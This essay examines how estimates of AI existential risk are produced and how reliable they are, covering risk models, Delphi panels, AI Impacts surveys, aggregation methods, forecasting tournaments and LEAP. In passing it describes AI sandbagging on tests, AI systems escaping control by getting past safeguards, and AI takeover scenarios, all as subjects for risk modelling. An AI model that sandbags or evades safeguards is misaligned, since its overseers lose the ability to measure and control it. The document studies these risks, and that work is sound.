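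The model still leaves out some dependencies. For example, more criminals would presumably try an attack if it succeeded more often, but the model treats the number of attackers and their success rate separately. Engineers normally add a "leak" term to account for routes to harm that a model has left out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so their estimate excludes those routes, just as Carlsmith's excludes catastrophes that fall outside his premises.

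### The Delphi method and IDEA

The experts' answers come from a version of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panel members first answer separately, then see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets them learn from each other while making it harder for a confident or senior person to sway the others at the start.

The version here is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts investigate the question, make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then make second private estimates. The organisers combine the second estimates, and the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

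In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and used a human panel for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so answering in full meant giving 50 estimates per round, each with a range and an explanation.

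Some of the answers were clearly wrong. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a value a third as large, which would mean AI made attackers worse off. An error of that size in one factor makes the expert's total three times too low. Another expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of capability, although an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks should help criminals more than one that can solve only the easiest.

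The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be far from the truth. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the future systems that people most want to know about.

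Filling in all nine risk models required thousands of estimates, so the researchers had a language model play five invented cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the human one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found the same pattern for p(doom), with researchers' answers varying five times as much as those of language models. Such agreement may only mean that the language models learned from similar text.

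The results indicated that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### From cyberattacks to loss of control

The team started with cyberattacks because AI was already making them worse and because people can count attacks and add up losses in dollars. Loss of control has no baseline, since without AI there is nothing to lose control of, so estimates of it lack both a source of data and a way to be checked. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe how they secretly altered three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. They tested only one person, but nobody could run the same test for loss of control, because nobody knows the correct values, and an expert's figure that was three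 times too low would not stand out.

They nevertheless think the method could be extended to loss of control, because that also involves an actor (here the AI system itself), a series of steps and a measurable harm. A risk model might include how many capable systems are in use, how often one has a chance to escape control, how likely it is to try, how likely it is to get past each safeguard, and how likely people are to recover afterwards. Benchmarks help estimate the chance of getting past safeguards, since they measure what a system can do, but they don't measure whether it would try. A system might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect the chance that tests understate capabilities to matter more than any other input once a risk model includes it.

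The measure of harm would have to change too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems to be infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a model of existential catastrophe would do better to report only the probability.

Someone would also need a way to check whether the model was wrong. One of the cyber models predicts a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve all the tasks in a particular benchmark, and security companies could watch for that rise. A loss-of-control model could predict smaller events, such as how often systems get around safeguards in tests. Accurate predictions of those events would support the early steps of the model but would be much weaker evidence about whether humanity could recover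 from a large failure.

Several groups have tried to assess loss of control more systematically, but they have generally not produced a probability. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear industry's methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that those methods assume engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems that do many different things in unpredictable settings. In Wisakanto's version, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm and place the risk in broad bands instead of giving exact figures. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods.

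*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing experiments on how well they measure what they claim to measure and whether their results would carry over to the real world. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak but attributed this to immature tests rather than low risk, so the rating does not imply a small probability.

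*CENTRY* (2026) offers a model for continually updating estimates of AI risk. It defines risk as expected harm, which depends on the probability of every harmful outcome, but the model has no direct measurements of those probabilities. Test data can help only if someone also judges what they imply, and the data don't determine which judgment is correct. Suppose a person has a 5% credence in catastrophe and then sees a worrying test result. Their credence should rise to 9.5% if they think the result is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, but stay at 5% if they think it is equally likely in both.

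*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) comes closest to providing a number for loss of control. It scores AI systems on several factors and multiplies the scores, much as Carlsmith multiplies his credences. In simulations, the combined score had a correlation of 0.57 with the risk that systems later showed, so it has some value for comparing them. But it measures how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control, not the probability that they will. Converting a score into a probability would require knowing how often systems with that score escape control in the real world, and how often an escape becomes permanent.

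## What do surveys of experts measure?

When researchers can't get a probability from past cases or a risk model, they can ask people who know the technology how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, and combine the answers. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents give a percentage and, unlike Carlsmith, don't have to explain how they got it.

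### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2022 these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. The invitation describes the subject as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. AI Impacts pays respondents, usually $50, and sends several reminders.

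In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe two rounds of a survey. In 2022, 738 people took part, or 17% of those invited, and in October 2023, 2,778 did, or 15%. To keep the survey short, each person received a random selection of the questions. Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of three versions of the question about extinction. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks about the same outcome when its cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a time limit of 100 years to the general version.

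Everyone also answered a question in a different format, dividing 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They were told to assume that such intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point.

| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
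|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment (general) | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

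AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

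The median doubled in 14 months, from 5% to 10%, but few people need to have changed their minds. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people answer 10% or higher. Across the three versions of the question, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which was enough to move the median. The mean for the general question rose by only two percentage points.

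### Who answers

The result depends heavily on whom the organisers ask. In February 2026, a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The most similar AI Impacts question, about the next 100 years, had a median answer of 5% in 2023. The surveys are more than two years apart, but most of the difference probably comes from the respondents. People who already think AI is very dangerous are more likely to make a career of preventing the danger. Safety leaders have also spent longer on the arguments than most other researchers, and may have learned from them. The survey can't separate these explanations, so an outsider can't use it to decide whether to trust the safety leaders more or less than everyone else.

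The same problem affects AI researchers in general, possibly in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this group may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought AI research was likely to end in disaster might well have chosen another career. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts also probably hears from too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds researchers' names.

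Audiences and interviewees select themselves even more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to people attending a discussion at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The researchers attribute the difference from the 2023 survey partly to who chose to attend, but they had also changed the wording and response format, and AI had advanced since 2023. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. One put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

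AI Impacts avoids most of this by inviting whole lists of authors, but 85% of the people it invited in 2023 did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

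Without assumptions about the missing 85%, the survey shows only that between 7% and 92% of everyone invited would give a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who answered the general question. The share is 7% if none of the missing people would give such a probability, and 92% if all of them would. A larger sample narrows this range only if it includes a larger share of the people invited.

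Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the true figure can't be far from the reported one. The invitation did not mention the questions about extinction, so they can't be why most people declined. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 47% to 40%. Of the people who did start, 95% finished.

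She also checked whether people with a strong interest in AI risk had raised the median. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers can't be more than a small part of the sample. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median was still 5%. Some groups were less likely to reply, but their answers didn't all differ from the average in the same direction. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher.

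These checks make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5% median. They tell us less about people who never opened the survey, some of whom may have recognised AI Impacts or remembered an earlier round. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be 31% rather than 47%. That would weaken a claim that about half of all AI researchers hold this view, but thousands of people on the invitation list would still hold it.

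### How much thought an answer gets

The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects, so some respondents may spend less than a minute on the extinction question. Carlsmith, by comparison, wrote a long report to arrive at his 5% estimate.

The answers about timing show how unstable quick estimates can be. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Question order may explain part of the gap, since the occupations group had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

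In another comparison, the event was the same and only the form of the answer differed. Some respondents gave the year by which they would be 50% confident of high-level machine intelligence, and others gave its probability by certain fixed years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. If people had a settled forecast in mind, they would give the same one in either form.

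Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their individual answers differ too much for most to be accurate. They add that the average of many rough guesses can still be good, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If a question's wording makes nearly everyone's answer too late or too high, the average will be off by as much as the individual answers are. The 17-year gap reflects this kind of shared error. Grace and colleagues also conclude that large framing effects are a reason to doubt the group's answer as well.

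Grace's main defence is that the surveys are useful even if the forecasts are poor. They disprove the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and they can do so even if the forecasts are wrong, as long as respondents are sincere. She adds that governments will act on somebody's guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, and would rather people respond with more careful analysis than act on the exact numbers.

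The argument about sincerity is strong, but a respondent can sincerely give extinction a 5% chance without being very worried about it. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The two answers are consistent, but many readers of the headline would not expect the same profession to give both.

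In Grace, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not. This is some evidence that more thought doesn't lower people's estimates, but it is weaker than it looks, because people who find the risk plausible have more reason to think about it. A better test would ask the same people for estimates before and after they had thought about it.

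In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers, and some preferred not to give a number, saying that too little is known for an estimate. Few such people show up in the AI Impacts results, where on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Answering meant entering a number, so a guess of 5% or 10% looks the same as an estimate that someone had worked out.

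### Wording

In 2023, the median answer was 10% for the version of the extinction question that specified loss of control, but 5% for the general version. These medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. The same thing had happened in 2022. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Grace suggested in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that it could be an accident of which people got which question, since the median is so near the divide between 5% and 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fits this explanation. It was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the general question, a gap small enough to be chance. But psychologists have often found that people judge a specific story more likely than the broader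 claim that includes it, and naming the cause may have had that effect here.

Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%, from 47% to 41%. Either most respondents who see a serious risk think it falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

The question with five outcomes had the same median as the general one, and AI Impacts cites this as a sign that the result is robust. But the mean was 16.2% for the general question and 9% for the extremely bad outcome. If anything, one would expect the second mean to be higher, because the question with five outcomes assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, while the general question leaves room for it never arriving. One reason for the lower mean may be the format, since a person with no firm view may drift towards 50% when there are two possibilities,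 catastrophe or no catastrophe, and towards 20% when there are five. Dividing 100% among five outcomes also reminds people that raising the probability of a bad outcome means lowering that of good ones.

The phrase about disempowerment also makes the answers harder to interpret. Grace included it to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people survived. She concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. That share may be low, she says, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. A headline that reports the median as a "10% chance of extinction" therefore goes beyond what the respondents said.

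The same 10% can also refer to a much milder outcome. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm in the next five years unless developers add more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That $100 billion is a tenth of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which he treated as an early stage of a catastrophe.

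Other questions don't ask for a probability. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry about AI. The most common answer, malicious use, got 11%. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which they can already see, so this result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, though some people have read it as a refutation of them. The AI Impacts surveys show the same order of priorities. In 2024, 83% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

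### Percentages or odds

The largest effect of wording comes from an experiment on the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute described in its 2023 report on a forecasting tournament. The institute's researchers asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In another version of the question, they first gave the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that answers to this version were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

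The two numbers can't both be good estimates of the same risk, and perhaps neither is. People asked for a percentage tend to choose whole numbers, and the lowest whole number above zero is 1%. People who have just read about lightning have seen a very small number and may give an answer close to it. The new form added examples and changed the units, so we can't tell from the comparison which change affected the answers more.

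Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something much smaller. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many other respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant a tiny chance. She adds that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public is, and that the answers given as odds may not be the more accurate ones.

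Grace's argument about whole numbers counts against the explanation that people have a tiny probability in mind and write it down wrongly. But the experiment suggests that they may have no probability in mind, only a feeling that extinction is unlikely but possible. They could naturally express that feeling as 5% on a percentage scale or as one in a million on a scale that includes lightning strikes. If AI researchers answer in this way, the survey measures how they translate a feeling into the format that the questionnaire offers. Giving some of the researchers the odds version would test this. Little change in their answers would support Grace, while a fall of even two orders of magnitude would make the 5% and 10% medians very hard to interpret.

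A report can also misdescribe a survey's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented experts' predictions of how a panel would vote as plain probabilities.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The choice of method for combining these into one number can change the result fourfold.

The mean adds the probabilities and divides by five, which gives 21.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 4. The geometric mean of odds for n people is

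O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

where each o is one person's odds, and O/(1 + O) turns the result back into a probability. In the example, the five odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. Their product is about 0.00000053, the fifth root of that is 0.0556, and the probability is 5.3%.

The table changes the five answers in various ways to show what each method responds to.

| Change to the answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
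|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 80% becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 21.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Everybody's odds double | 26.8% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Everybody's odds fall to a tenth | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the correct probability but has no idea which one, for the same reason as in the two-premise example earlier. Its drawback is that the highest answers dominate. The expert who said 80% contributes 16 of the mean's 21.2 percentage points, while changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% barely affects the mean. The same happens in real surveys. Given the quartiles that Hanania reports for the 2024 round, the lower three quarters of the answers can contribute at most 9 points to a mean of about 18%, so at least half of the mean comes from the most worried quarter of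 the researchers.

The median protects against this, and against people who misread the question or type 100% in protest, because no single person can move it far. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, and when answers bunch at round numbers it can stay the same for years and then double, as it did between 2023 and 2024. Medians for a set of outcomes that covers every possibility also need not add up to 100%, as means would. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which the median probabilities for five effects of high-level machine intelligence, meant to cover every possibility, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, a total of 75%.

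The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it compares answers by their ratios. A person who says 0.1% disagrees with one who says 1% by a factor of ten, which is a serious disagreement even though the two numbers are less than a point apart. The method also gives the same result whether the answers are combined before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all five experts see a test result that they consider twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each should double their odds, and the geometric mean then doubles as well, from odds of 0.056 to 0.111. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order matters. Averaging the experts' new probabilities gives 26.8%, while doubling the odds of the old average gives 35%. The order doesn't matter for the median when the number of experts is odd.

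Very small answers can distort the geometric mean, and a single 0% makes it zero whatever everyone else answers. An analyst has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the third row of the table shows how much the result depends on that choice. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in her surveys stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She is right that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean, but it would be the main problem for anyone who combined her data using the geometric mean of odds.

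The choice of method should therefore depend on why the answers differ. If they reflect rival theories of the risk, one of which may be right, there is a good case for the mean. If they are rough readings of roughly the same evidence, the geometric mean or the median makes more sense, and the median is safer when some answers are careless. In surveys of AI researchers, the answers probably differ for all of these reasons.

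None of the methods can remove an error that everyone shares. In the last row of the table, all five experts had given odds ten times too high, perhaps because the question asked for a percentage, and correcting for this lowers every version of the group's answer. Respondents who have read the same articles and seen the same earlier polls also do not give independent judgements, even if there are thousands of them. This problem is even clearer for the language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, whose median answer to the general question was 10.0%.

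## What do tournaments and standing panels add?

The AI Impacts surveys offer respondents no extra reward for careful answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It rewarded participants both for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Most of the experts knew a lot about a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war, but had no forecasting record. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she may have swapped the two numbers, because her table of AI forecasts has answers from 88 superforecasters.

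Participants began by forecasting alone. Over four stages they joined teams, argued about the questions and revised their forecasts, and each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Reciprocal scoring

A proper scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome, which would mean waiting until 2100 to pay forecasters for some questions. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts. They scored higher when these predictions were closer to the groups' actual forecasts.

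Suppose forecasters are asked to predict the superforecasters' median probability for some disaster, and their penalty is the squared error of that prediction, whether or not the disaster happens. The median turns out to be 2%. Ana thinks the chance of the disaster is 10% but predicts a median of 3%, so her penalty is (0.03 − 0.02)², or 0.0001. Ben also thinks the chance is 10%, but he expects other careful people to agree with him and predicts a median of 10%. His penalty is 0.0064, which is 64 times as large.

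The method assumes that good evidence persuades careful people in similar ways. If Ana doesn't know what the others think, her best guide is the evidence they will also see, so she has a reason to study it. But the rule can reward people for predicting a mistake that everyone else makes. If 10% was the better estimate and the superforecasters had all overlooked the same danger, Ana would score better by expecting them to overlook it. She could give 10% as her own forecast without penalty, but she would get no reward for being right, because the rule scores only her prediction about the others.

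In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. The 16 top-scoring superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five top-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also predict short-range events more accurately, which would be a reason to trust the lower numbers. Nobody knows yet whether they are also more accurate about events decades away.

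Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. This may be because superforecasters are, as Hadshar points out, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Many people also assume that others think as they do. If participants did this, those with low forecasts would have predicted a median close to the superforecasters' low one without knowing anything more about AI.

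### The tournament's forecasts

The tournament asked about global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and about extinction, defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, so the forecasts are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Ord's. The table gives medians for the 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

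| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high. Months of team discussion had not closed the gap in these final forecasts.

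Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Some teams argued that killing everybody would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. Others replied that AI systems might make the Earth uninhabitable without setting out to kill anyone, for instance by using up resources that humans need or by cooling the planet to suit themselves. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the figure for AI, but thought them only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction.

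Part of the gap between the groups is about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that changes the world as profoundly as such AI would. Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070 and, in a separate question, if an economic boom by then raised world output more than 15% above its previous peak within a year.

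| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| If the economic boom happens by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

(The top row differs from the earlier table because fewer people answered this survey.) The ratio shrinks, but the experts still give a higher probability under either assumption. If the groups disagreed only about when powerful AI would arrive, these assumptions should have brought their answers together, so they also disagree about how dangerous it would be. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

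Estimates differ much more within each group than between the groups. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. For 2030, at least one superforecaster gave exactly 0%, while another began the tournament at 21.9%. Two AI experts gave far lower answers for 2100 than the rest, who ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is therefore not a view that most of them share. Some skilled forecasters also give much higher numbers. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a separate forecasting group, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe happened before AI was capable of a takeover. This doesn't contradict the tournament's 2.13% for AI killing a tenth of humanity, because a takeover need not kill that many people, but it suggests a very different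 view of the danger.

Hadshar doesn't claim that the tournament's forecasts are more accurate than survey forecasts. Tournament participants thought for much longer than survey respondents and had to explain their reasoning, but there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

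Participants could give a low probability and still think the risk important. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI only when they had to divide $50 billion in the final survey, assuming that nobody was spending anything yet. They may have thought that work on AI was underfunded for the size of the risk, even though nuclear war deserved more money in total.

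### LEAP and its scenarios

A tournament records forecasts from only one period, and this one is now four years old. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in repeated waves. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable. He objects to probabilities of existential risk, but not to forecasting in general.

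LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI, with the same threshold as the tournament. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

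| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking about scenarios separates how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it will be if it does, which a single p(doom) combines. A reader who expects slow progress can use the top row without guessing how fast the experts thought AI would improve. The answers also indicate that speed matters a great deal to the experts. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules.

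The table doesn't give an overall probability, which also depends on how likely each scenario is, as with Christiano's coin flip. The overall probability for 2100 would be 3.6% if rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress had the remaining 80%, and 7.6% if rapid progress had a 70% chance. Progress could also fall between the two scenarios. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so the 2% for slow progress includes futures in which AI surpasses humans in 2040.

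Nor does the table say how much risk the world would avoid by slowing AI down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that speed has no effect on danger and everything depends on how well governments work. The chance of catastrophe is 1% in a well-governed world and 11% in a badly governed one. If 90% of slow worlds are well governed but only 10% of rapid ones are, then

slow: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

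rapid: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11% = 10%

These are exactly the experts' figures for 2100, although in this example slowing AI down in a badly governed world would achieve nothing. The experts' explanations make clear that they think speed itself adds danger, but it's impossible to tell from their probabilities alone how much of the fivefold difference comes from speed. The institute says only that the scenarios "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

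The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, while LEAP's experts gave 10% even when they did assume it. The difference could easily come from who took part, since the tournament had only 30 AI experts, though experts may also have become less worried as AI improved. A standing panel has an advantage here because the institute can repeat a question to the same people, so a change in the answers is more likely to mean that they have changed their minds.

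In the ninth wave, respondents also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. For the rapid scenario, the median expert gave 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was about two thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Some forecasters gave AI a large share because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which it played no part. Here too, the answer depends on how a person decides whether to attribute a catastrophe to AI.

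Superforecasters were at least as concerned as experts about smaller harms. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

A question's exact wording can determine whether an event counts. On another question in the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

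### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The 10% chance of catastrophic harm that NDTV reported came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method. The experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures against them.

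The threshold for "catastrophe" here is far lower than in the tournament or LEAP. It could be met by a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the number needed for a global catastrophe. The financial threshold is lower still, since a long failure of the world's payment systems could meet it without killing anybody.

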